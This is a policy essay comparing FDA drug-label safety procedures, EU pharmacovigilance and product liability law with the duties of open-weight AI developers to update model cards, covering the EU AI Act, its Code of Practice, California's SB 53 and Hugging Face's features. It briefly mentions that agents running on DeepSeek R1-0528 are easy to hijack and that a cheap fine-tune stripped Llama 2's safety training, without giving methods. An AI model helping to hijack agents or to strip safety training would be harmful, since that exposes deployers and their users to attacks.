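Until 2007, FDA could ask a company to change a drug's label but had few ways to force the change. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) describes these negotiations as often protracted. If they failed, FDA could start proceedings to withdraw the drug, but that would also take it away from patients who benefited. FDA could also warn the public itself, or take legal action if it thought the missing warning made the label unlawful. In 2007 Congress added section 505(o)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows FDA to require a safety change to a label and, if necessary, order it.

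In September 2025, FDA published a draft revision of its guide to the procedure, *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025). FDA had not finalised it by 20 October 2026, the date of the latest entry in its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, so the draft has not yet replaced the 2013 version. The main deadlines come from the statute and apply whatever happens to the draft.

FDA can use this power when it has "new safety information" that it thinks belongs on the label. The information may come from a trial, a report of harm, a study done after approval, the peer-reviewed literature, a surveillance system such as Sentinel, or other scientific data that FDA considers appropriate. It must concern a serious risk that FDA has become aware of since approving the drug, or the effectiveness of a special risk-management programme for the drug. A new analysis of old data also counts as new information. Since 2018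 the law has also covered reduced effectiveness, such as when an interaction with another medicine weakens a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. New information about a minor risk does not qualify, though a company may add it through the ordinary label-change procedure.

The process begins with a notification letter. FDA generally includes the source of the new information, a short description of the risk and its own proposed wording. The company must then submit a revised label or a rebuttal explaining why no change is justified. The draft gives these time limits, in calendar days:

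| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company submits a revised label or a rebuttal | 30 days from FDA's letter |
| FDA approves the label if the company has accepted its wording | Goal of 45 days from receipt |
| Otherwise, FDA and the company discuss the disagreement | Up to 30 days from receipt, unless FDA extends it |
| FDA approves an agreed text or issues an order | 15 days from the end of the discussion |
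| Company appeals against the order | 5 days from the order |
| Company submits the label as ordered, if it does not appeal | 15 days from the order |
| FDA approves the ordered label | Generally 15 days from receipt |
| Company puts the approved label on its website | 10 days from approval |

A company that disputes the wording throughout, but does not appeal, could delay the new label by about 115 days if FDA grants no extension. If a company does not reply within 30 days, it loses its chance to discuss the change and FDA can issue an order at once, though FDA expects orders to be rare. A company that neither obeys an order nor appeals it breaks the law and faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million in a single proceeding. FDA can also seek to have the drug seized. The fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful drug, so the threat to its sale is probably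 the stronger incentive.

When a risk affects a whole class of drugs, FDA writes to all the companies at about the same time. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes Under Section 505(o)(4) of the FD&C Act* (2019), a manual for its staff, calls for the same wording on every label in the class unless there is a sound scientific reason for a difference. Staff can extend the discussion period to coordinate the replies, but if one company disputes an order, they do not delay the other companies' labels.

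These deadlines start only when FDA sends its letter. FDA announced the GLP-1 change after more than two years of research and review, and section 505(o)(4) sets no deadline for that stage. Similar deadlines for model cards would speed up the editing but not the decision about whether a finding is sound.

Companies and researchers disagree about how public the process should be. *Safety label guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarises their comments on the draft. The drug industry group PhRMA asked FDA not to announce a required change before the process is complete, arguing that an early announcement looks final and could damage a product's reputation even if FDA later drops the change. A Yale group wanted FDA to publish its notification letters, with commercial secrets removed, and to include a summary of its reasoning. FDA publishes every order but normally keeps a letter about a single drug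 confidential, so doctors may not know that a change is under discussion.

Outsiders can ask the FDA to use this power. According to FDA Law Blog (2026), Marc Matrana, a cancer specialist, petitioned the agency in June 2026 to change the labels of six immunotherapy drugs. He argued that they work poorly as a first treatment for lung cancer patients whose tumours have certain genetic changes, and that revised clinical guidelines counted as new safety information. The FDA has authority over the companies whose labels he wanted changed, whereas someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can only ask the repository's owner to update the warnings.

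### Warnings a company can add itself

A company normally needs FDA approval before changing a drug's label, but it can strengthen a warning on its own initiative. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), it can start using the revised label as soon as FDA receives its submission. It can also add safer dosing instructions or delete a false claim this way, but it cannot weaken a warning. The change must reflect "newly acquired information", and FDA (2008) specified that a new or stronger warning needs sufficient evidence of a causal association, though not proof. FDA reviews the submission afterwards and can reject it.

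This exception made it easier to sue companies for inadequate warnings. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, using a method that risked the drug entering an artery. The label mentioned this danger but did not rule out the method. Wyeth argued that federal law had prevented it from giving a stronger warning than the one FDA had approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own and was responsible for its label at all times.

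A company can defeat a failure-to-warn claim by showing that FDA would have rejected the warning. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), it has to show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA told it that it would not approve the change (Kendall, de Vastey and Welsh, 2022, *FDA Preemption and Albrecht's Progeny*). The company can also argue that it had no new information that would have allowed it to change the label on its own, but under *Hickey v Hospira Incorporated* (2024) it has to prove this. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives manufacturers a reason to update labels before FDA writes to them.

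### The European procedure

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee assesses safety signals. Its members include experts from national regulators and representatives of patients and health professionals. The committee meets monthly, can request more data from companies, and recommends changes to the product information. Companies then apply to make those changes. In some disputed or wide-ranging cases, the recommendation goes to a second committee, and the European Commission may then issue a legally binding decision.

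The committee reached its conclusion on semaglutide and NAION in June 2025, five months after starting its review and 17 months before FDA's announcement. It classed NAION as a very rare side effect, affecting up to one in 10,000 users. FDA's announcement covered the whole class of GLP-1 drugs rather than semaglutide alone. Competent regulators can evidently differ by more than a year on when the evidence justifies a warning, and also on which products should carry it.

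### Boxed warnings, letters and the time they take to appear

FDA can choose how prominent to make a warning. The GLP-1 warning went into "Warnings and Precautions", an ordinary section of the label. For the most serious risks, FDA uses a boxed warning, which has a black border and appears at the start of the full prescribing information. Manufacturers also send doctors and pharmacists letters about important changes. These letters are push notices, while a revised label on a website is a pull notice, which readers have to look up themselves. Either kind of notice may or may not change what doctors prescribe.

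*A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) examined changes to boxed warnings between January 2015 and January 2024. After duplicates and incomplete entries were excluded, 225 changes remained. The FDA had added 65 warnings (29%), revised 151 (67%) and removed nine (4%). For 78% of the new and revised warnings, the evidence came from studies done after the drug was on the market.

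The nine removals show that labels can become less alarming as evidence improves. In 2020, FDA removed the boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin after new trials indicated a lower risk than the agency had described. If developers only ever added hazards to model cards, readers would find it harder to tell which ones still mattered. Rajendran and colleagues similarly think drug warnings are so numerous that important ones fail to reach doctors.

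Serious new warnings often come years after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), FDA later withdrew the drug, added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication about a new risk. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years. The asthma drug montelukast went on sale in 1998, but FDA did not add a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts, until 2020.

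The GLP-1 warning covered drugs of very different ages. FDA approved the first drug in the class in 2005 and the newest, orforglipron, in 2026. The newest drug therefore has to carry a warning about a risk discovered mainly through older ones. Similar warnings might help with open-weight models, which can also inherit faults from earlier models. But the time drugs take to receive warnings is a poor guide to how long models will take, because people replace models far more often than medicines.

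### How a change reaches generic copies

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and is approved based on the brand's safety and effectiveness data. It must generally carry the same label too. FDA's *Revising ANDA Labeling Following Revision of the RLD Labeling* (2024) explains this requirement (the RLD, or reference listed drug, is normally the brand-name product). Some differences are allowed, such as when a patent still protects one of the brand's uses. When the brand's label changes, the generic manufacturer is responsible for noticing and should submit a matching label as early as possible. FDA offers a searchable database and email alerts to help manufacturers track changes, and it can withdraw approval from a generic drug whose label no longer matches.

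For a change under section 505(o)(4), FDA usually contacts the generic manufacturers after approving the brand's new text. They have 30 days from FDA's notice to submit the same change, and they can start using the new label once FDA receives their submission. If the brand has left the market, section 505(o)(4) lets FDA require a change from the generic manufacturers directly. For example, the maker of Byetta, the original brand of exenatide, withdrew the brand's approval for reasons unrelated to safety, and only generic versions remain on sale.

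Different manufacturers' labels for the same drug do not always match. Duke, Friedlin and Li (2013) compared the published labels of 1,040 drugs, each with labels from more than one manufacturer, and found differences in the safety information for 68% of them, partly because some labels were out of date. Most of the differences were small, and a comparison made at one time cannot show how long changes took to spread. Still, the result is concerning because every manufacturer had a legal duty to keep its label accurate and a regulator able to enforce that duty.

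The "same label" rule can block failure-to-warn claims by patients who took a generic drug. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide for several years. They sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately about long-term use. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them because federal law required the generic label to match the brand's, so the manufacturers could not have strengthened it on their own. The Court acknowledged that they could have pursued their claims under *Wyeth v. Levine* if their pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name drug.

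In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen warnings without waiting for its approval, as brand-name companies can, but it abandoned the proposal in 2018. Generic manufacturers still have to collect and report harms, but they have less reason than a company that patients can sue to push for a better warning. Makers of derivative models, by contrast, can edit their own model cards whenever they like, but they have no general duty to copy a new warning from the original model.

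### How much of this would work for open-weight models

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose adapting pharmacovigilance methods to monitor AI systems in healthcare, and think the same ideas could improve responses to AI incidents elsewhere. Healthcare is probably the easiest place to start, because a hospital normally knows which systems it has bought, keeps patient records, and employs people who are used to reporting side effects. Deployers of open-weight models may have none of these advantages, so each part of the drug system needs to be considered separately.

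FDA can dictate a warning because a company needs its approval to sell a drug. AISI and CAISI have no such power over developers. Hugging Face could set conditions for the models it hosts, but a developer could publish elsewhere. The obligation to revise or rebut could still work without a regulator. A developer could promise to answer every well-supported flaw report within 30 days, either by changing the model card or by publishing its reasons for not changing it. Outsiders could then at least tell whether the developer had considered a report or ignored it. Developers can already strengthen the warnings in a model card without anyone's approval.

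Like drugs, the best-known open-weight models have an identifiable manufacturer, such as OpenAI, Alibaba or Moonshot. But a popular fine-tune may come from an anonymous account whose owner has stopped answering messages. FDA keeps its authority over a drug until the approval is formally withdrawn, even if the company no longer sells it. An equivalent rule for models would have to specify who must maintain a model card after its author stops doing so, and Hugging Face may be the only candidate able to do it.

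The FDA could calculate rates of NAION because health-care data recorded who had started each drug and what happened to them afterwards. For open-weight models, download counts do not measure how many people use a model, for what purpose or for how long. One downloaded copy may serve a million customers, and a thousand others may never be used. Hosting services could supply figures for the copies they run, but nobody can count requests to models on private computers. Without reliable usage figures, a rise in reported harms could mean only that more people are using the model.

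The proportional reporting ratio could help detect new risks in open-weight models because it does not need usage figures. If successful hijackings made up 15% of the flaw reports about one model and 3% of those about all others, the ratio would again be 5, and somebody should investigate. The calculation would need a large shared collection of reports that use consistent terms for each kind of failure and identify the exact model and version. FDA receives well over a million reports a year, while the collection that Rao and colleagues compared with model cards had only 869 incidents for AI of every kind. The standard form that Longpre and colleagues designed could make reports more consistent, but AI companies, unlike drug makers, have no general duty to look for harms and report them. Publicity would also affect reports about AI as much as it affects reports about drugs.

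Once someone has found a signal of a possible risk, it should often be easier to test in a model than in a drug. FDA cannot give a suspect drug to 30,000 people to see how many lose their sight, but a researcher can send 30,000 prompts to a copy of a model in a safe test environment, and anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the experiment. Researchers can establish how the model behaves this way, often in much less than 28 months, but they cannot learn how often real users send such prompts or whether the answers harm anyone. AI developers therefore have less excuse than drug companies for taking a long time to confirm a flaw in the model itself, although measuring the resulting harm may take just as long.

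A patient normally needs a doctor's prescription to get the drugs covered by FDA's system, and a pharmacist provides another check. Manufacturers can find and write to these licensed professionals, who can apply a general warning to a particular patient. An open-weight model reaches its deployer without any such intermediary. The deployer may play a similar role for its own customers by deciding what the model may do and which safeguards to add, but it doesn't need a licence, and the developer may not know how to contact it. Companies that host models for others already know their customers and could pass on a warning, as a pharmacist does.

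The "same label" rule makes sense for generic drugs because they contain the same active ingredient as the brand. It would also suit an exact copy of a model's weights in another repository. It suits derivatives less well, because fine-tuning may remove the original fault, make it worse or add a new one. Forcing every derivative to repeat its parent's card could therefore make some cards wrong. FDA's approach to drug classes is a better guide, because it applies the same warning to every product unless there is evidence that one of them differs. Under that approach, the maker of a derivative would either carry over the parent's new warning or publish a test showing that it does not apply. Platforms could find many of the affected repositories through the field that names a model's parent, but they would miss derivatives whose makers left it blank.

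## What the law requires once a model has been released

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to keep a model's documentation up to date after release, but it exempts many open-weight models. California's law on the most advanced models mainly covers what a developer publishes at release. Neither law requires a developer to contact people who already have a copy. American product liability law comes closer to requiring this, because courts in some states can hold a seller responsible for failing to warn customers about a danger it discovered after the sale.

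### The European duty to keep documents current

The AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also make information available to "downstream providers", the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, making it the nearest legal equivalent to a model card.

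The provider must keep both sets of documents up to date. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this duty lasts for the model's entire lifecycle, including its development, availability on the market and use. Taken literally, the duty for an open-weight model would continue for as long as anybody ran a copy. But the guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and they set no deadline for adding a new finding.

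It is also unclear which findings a provider has to add. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the downstream documentation as covering intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. A newly discovered jailbreak does not clearly belong in any of these categories. But a provider that left out a serious jailbreak would struggle to argue that its documents gave a good understanding of the model's limitations.

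The regulation described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but left these two duties unchanged. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products in August 2028. Companies building such systems probably have the strongest reasons to ask for a model's documentation, and they now have more time before their own obligations begin.

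### Who is outside the duty

Neither documentation duty applies to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless it is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

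DeepSeek's R1-0528, which American evaluators found easy to hijack, is probably exempt. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). For the base model behind R1, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The later training that turned it into R1 added relatively little. DeepSeek also released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. These two duties do not require DeepSeek to tell anyone about the hijacking results unless the Commission designates the model.

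The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that models with public weights, architecture and usage information are already highly transparent. This is a good reason not to require a description of the architecture, but a weaker reason not to require disclosure of newly discovered risks. A deployer can use the weights to test for a flaw, but will not learn from them that someone else has found one.

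Under the Commission's guidelines, an exempt developer must still publish the model's limitations as part of the minimum usage information required for the exemption. One could argue that a developer loses the exemption if it learns that its statement of limitations is wrong but leaves it online. The guidelines do not include that rule, and no court appears to have considered the question.

The exemption also depends on the licence. A developer does not qualify if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences include the requirement for large users, so Meta would have to keep documentation for those models up to date even if they were too small to pose systemic risk.

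Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and the guidelines treat collecting personal data as payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. This affects warnings because a developer has to know who its users are before it can notify them. The guidelines permit user verification as a reasonable safety measure, so a list of email addresses used only for security notices would probably be acceptable, but using the same list for marketing would risk losing the exemption. It is less clear whether a notice about biased medical answers, for example, concerns "the security of the model".

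Most makers of derivatives are also outside the duty. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a base model the size of DeepSeek's, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications reach this level. Anyone whose modification does reach it has to document only the modification.

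Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. The experiment that removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 cost less than $200, so it could not have come near the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a derivative as a new model, but if its maker relied on the threshold alone, they would conclude that the Act required no documentation.

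Hosting a model does not make a platform its provider. If a developer uploads its model to a repository run by another company, such as Hugging Face, the developer alone remains responsible for the documentation. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, including R1-0528, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency measures cover the documents required by Article 53, so they do not apply to exempt open-source models. Its safety measures apply only to models with systemic risk, whether or not they are open. For these models, a company that has signed the Code writes a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable.

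The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* contains Measures 1.1 and 1.2, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the others:

| Measure | What the signatory must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Update the documentation when relevant information changes, and keep old versions until ten years after release | The AI Office on request; downstream providers receive the current version |
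| 1.2 | Publish contact details and answer downstream providers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances | The downstream provider that asked |
| 7.6 | Revise the Model Report when the case for accepting the risks has weakened materially, and add a dated changelog | The AI Office |
| 7.7 | Give access to the revised report within five business days of confirming it | The AI Office |
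| 10.2 | Publish a summary of the report and its updates, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The public |

None of these measures requires anyone to notify people who have already downloaded the model. Under Measure 1.2, a company can get an answer in two weeks, but it has no reason to ask unless it suspects a problem. The measure also covers only those who build the model into AI systems, so a firm that runs someone else's finished system would have to ask its supplier. The ten-year archive could help an investigator establish what a developer had told its customers and when, but Measure 1.1 does not make the old versions public.

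Measure 7.6 suits open-weight models better than most rules because several of its triggers can apply even if the weights have not changed. A signatory must revise the report if serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one, or if people are using it in materially different ways. It must also revise the report if new tools or more computing power at run time have materially changed what the model can do, or if better test methods suggest that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail, and revise the report if any of them occurs. These triggers cover nearly all the ways a model's known risk can change after release.

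The timing is much looser. A signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish a revision after learning that it is needed. The five business days in Measure 7.7 begin only after the company has approved the update internally, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company provides an interim report. FDA's deadlines for drug labels, by contrast, run from the date of the agency's letter, so a slow internal approval doesn't postpone them.

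A signatory must also send the AI Office updated reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A developer could easily use the first exception for an open-weight model by pointing out that the weights are the same. But new tools and better ways of drawing out the model's abilities can change what it can do without changing the weights, so the events that trigger an update matter more than the six-month schedule.

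Signatories must also monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include offering rewards for flaw reports and watching software repositories, public forums and social media. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, which happens automatically with open weights, and cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in rare cases. A deployer may therefore be able to read about a flaw even if the developer never adds it to the card. But under the Code, the monitoring period ends when the provider retires the model from the market, so a developer that deletes its repository can stop monitoring while other people continue to run their copies.

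Measure 10.2 is the only measure that could bring a new warning to a deployer who had not asked for it. The summary it calls for only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can leave out commercial secrets or details that would help an attacker. The company may post the summary on its own website, so someone who visits only the Hugging Face repository might not see it. A separate commitment requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but these reports go to the AI Office and national authorities.

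### Signatories and enforcement

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models, were not on the list.

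Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how they do so, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For companies that do sign, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

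The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, who have a legal right to complain if a model's provider breaks the rules. A company that has built a product on a model with outdated documentation could now report this to a regulator, unless the model is exempt.

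Public enforcement has otherwise focused on incidents at closed-model companies. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Recalling an open-weight model could remove the official repository and stop European companies from offering the model, but existing copies would remain.

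### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold and about 30 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's base model. The law does not exempt open-weight models. Developers must publish a transparency report covering intended uses and restrictions before or when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

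A new finding about a model whose weights have not changed does not require a new report. Developers must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and certain kinds of deception by the model. A lab test showing that a model can help with an attack would not normally qualify. Developers also do not have to send their incident reports to users.

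SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by continuing to publish a reassuring report after learning it was wrong. The developer would reply that it made the statement only once, in good faith, on the day of release. The statute does not specify which reading is correct. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

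New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in early December 2026; the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. It covers large developers of similarly advanced models and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Like SB 53, it requires them to report to the government but not to notify people who have already downloaded a model.

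Colorado came closest to requiring developers to send warnings directly to those using their systems. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. If a developer's tests showed that its system had probably caused unlawful discrimination, or a deployer sent it a credible report that this had happened, the developer had 90 days to inform the Attorney General and "all known deployers or other developers" of the system. The developer also had to keep a public statement about its systems accurate.

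The duty never took effect. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the 90-day discrimination notice and focuses on giving deployers documentation about a system's uses and known limitations, and on telling consumers about automated decisions.

Even the original would have reached few users of open-weight models. A general language model becomes a hiring system only when someone builds it into one, so the duty would usually have fallen on the company that built the hiring product. The word "known" limited the duty further, because a developer with a million anonymous downloads might have had nobody to notify.

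The federal government may also interfere with these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must still follow these laws unless a court or Congress blocks them.

### The American duty to warn after a sale

Product liability law could require a warning where no AI statute does. Under Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller or other commercial distributor is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. The Restatement is a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts decide whether to adopt it, and not all states recognise a duty to warn after a sale.

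A reasonable seller would give a warning only if four conditions are met. The table applies them to a finding like the one that attackers can easily hijack agents running on R1-0528.

| Condition | Anonymous download | Download registered to an email address |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk to people or property | Met if the evidence is sound and hijacking could cause injury or property damage | The same |
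| The seller can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk | Usually not met | Met for the person who registered, but not for people who later received a copy |
| A warning can reach them and they can act on it | Doubtful, because many will not see a public notice | Likely, because they can reduce the agent's permissions |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Harder to show if the seller has to search for users | Easier to show, because an email costs little |

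An anonymous download will usually fail the second condition. In *Lewis v. Ariens* (2001), the highest court in Massachusetts adopted section 10 but ruled against a man injured by a second-hand snow blower, because the manufacturer could not reasonably have identified him. Someone who runs a stranger's quantized copy of a fine-tune is in much the same position. The original developer may have an address for the maker of the fine-tune, but it has none for the people further down the chain.

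A developer still cannot safely ignore anonymous users. Under the Restatement's commentary, a seller may have to use public media when direct contact is impractical. Editing a model card and posting an announcement are much cheaper than the newspaper notices a manufacturer might have needed in 1998. A court might therefore expect a developer to do at least that much, reasoning that regular visitors to a repository are an identifiable group. I know of no decision that applies section 10 to model weights, so this remains an argument by analogy.

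A claim is much stronger if users had to register to download the model. In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), a case about a farm cultivator whose wing fell on a user, the Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 10 and required juries to consider its conditions. A developer that had users' addresses, knew of a dangerous flaw and sent no warning would struggle to show that a reasonable company would have done the same. The claimant would still have to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm.

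The second condition gives developers a legal reason not to learn who their users are, because collecting addresses makes it possible to warn people but also makes a developer easier to sue for not warning them. The first condition has a similar weakness, since courts expect drug manufacturers to keep testing their products after sale but generally do not expect this of other sellers.

Section 10 covers harm to people and property, so a company that only lost money would normally need to rely on a contract, and open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility. These disclaimers generally do not defeat claims for personal injury. Another obstacle is that courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but the app was a finished consumer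 service, not a set of weights.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

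The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading weights to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, so a university or a hobbyist would normally be exempt. The directive would cover a company that supplied the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it used for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the directive covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, and courts will probably have to decide.

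A business that builds exempt software into a commercial product becomes liable for that product. If a clinic's supplier puts a university's model into a triage tool and a fault in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim against the supplier but not the university. The supplier therefore has a financial reason to look for new warnings about the model, even though nobody has to send them.

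For developers the directive covers, liability depends largely on whether they still control the model after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the product was probably not defective when it went on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available then. If it still controls the product, which includes being able to supply software updates, it is also responsible for the later period and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. An open-weight developer can publish corrected weights but can't install them for users. The directive's preamble indicates that a manufacturer is not liable when an owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied, so publishing a fix should protect the developer better than doing nothing.

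A revised model card would offer less protection. Courts consider a product's instructions and warnings when deciding whether it is defective, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Unlike section 10, the directive also contains no separate duty to warn past users. It covers only products marketed after 9 December 2026, so the open-weight models already in circulation remain under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software. A new product that contains one of those models would come under the new directive.

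## Whether a revised warning reaches copies, derivatives and deployers

A revised model card appears only on the current page of the developer's own repository, so deployers see the warning only if they check that page. To reach those who don't, the developer needs either their contact details or a tool that shows the warning where they already work.

### Where the new text appears

| How the deployer gets the model | Does the deployer see the revised card? |
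|---|---|
| Current repository page | Yes, on a visit after the edit |
| Download by name in code | No, because the program loads the model without showing the card |
| Pinned older revision | No, because that revision contains the old card |
| Program for running models locally | Not unless it has a catalogue that copies the new text |
| Cloud company's catalogue | Only if the company updates its own description |
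| Mirror (a copy on another site) | Only if the mirror copies the edit and the deployer looks again |
| Product built on a derivative | Only if each supplier in the chain passes the warning on |

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* includes an example program that loads a model with one line of code containing the model's name. The software library downloads the weights and settings it needs and stores them on the user's computer, but it doesn't display the model card and normally doesn't download it. A company can therefore use the model regularly without anyone there reading about its risks.

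Careful deployers often "pin" a model by specifying one saved version of the repository in their code. This is good security practice because nobody can then swap the files without their noticing. But each saved version includes the README as it was at the time, so anyone who opens the model card at the pinned version will read the old warning.

Cloud companies know who their customers are and can usually tell which of them have used a particular model. A developer that sends a warning to a few cloud companies could therefore reach many deployers it doesn't know of, provided the companies forward it.

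### What Hugging Face's features can carry

Hugging Face has several ways to put information in front of a model's users, but it designed few of them for safety notices.

| Feature | What people see | Can it carry a safety notice? |
|---|---|---|
| new_version field | A banner on the old model's page linking to a newer one | No, it only announces a version |
| base_model field | A link from a derivative to its parent | No, but it helps the developer find derivatives |
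| Discussions | Posts on the model's Community tab | Yes |
| Gated access | A request form before the download | Yes, and the owner can also contact past applicants |
| not-for-all-audiences tag | A message to click through before reading the card | No, the message only concerns suitability for all audiences |
| Evaluation results | Test scores on the model's page | Only as a score |

Hugging Face's new_version banner is useful if the developer has fixed a flaw and released a corrected model. If version 2 links to version 3 and version 3 links to version 4, the page for version 2 shows version 4, so visitors don't have to follow the chain. But visitors can't tell from the banner whether the new model fixes a dangerous fault or is just better at mathematics, and a developer who has no successor model has nothing to link to.

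The banner also depends on the repository's owner. In *Point to newer version*, a Hugging Face staff member (username victor) proposed adding one to the card for DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek released a successor, V3, in December 2024. In November 2025 the proposal was still open and had no replies, although the platform marked it as ready to merge automatically. This is only one case, and ignoring a version banner is much less serious than ignoring a hazard, but it shows that an owner can leave a proposal unanswered even when the platform's own staff have already written the edit.

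The click-through message is Hugging Face's closest equivalent to a boxed warning. The platform can evidently make visitors acknowledge a message before they see a card, so it could do the same for a serious new hazard if it added a tag for one.

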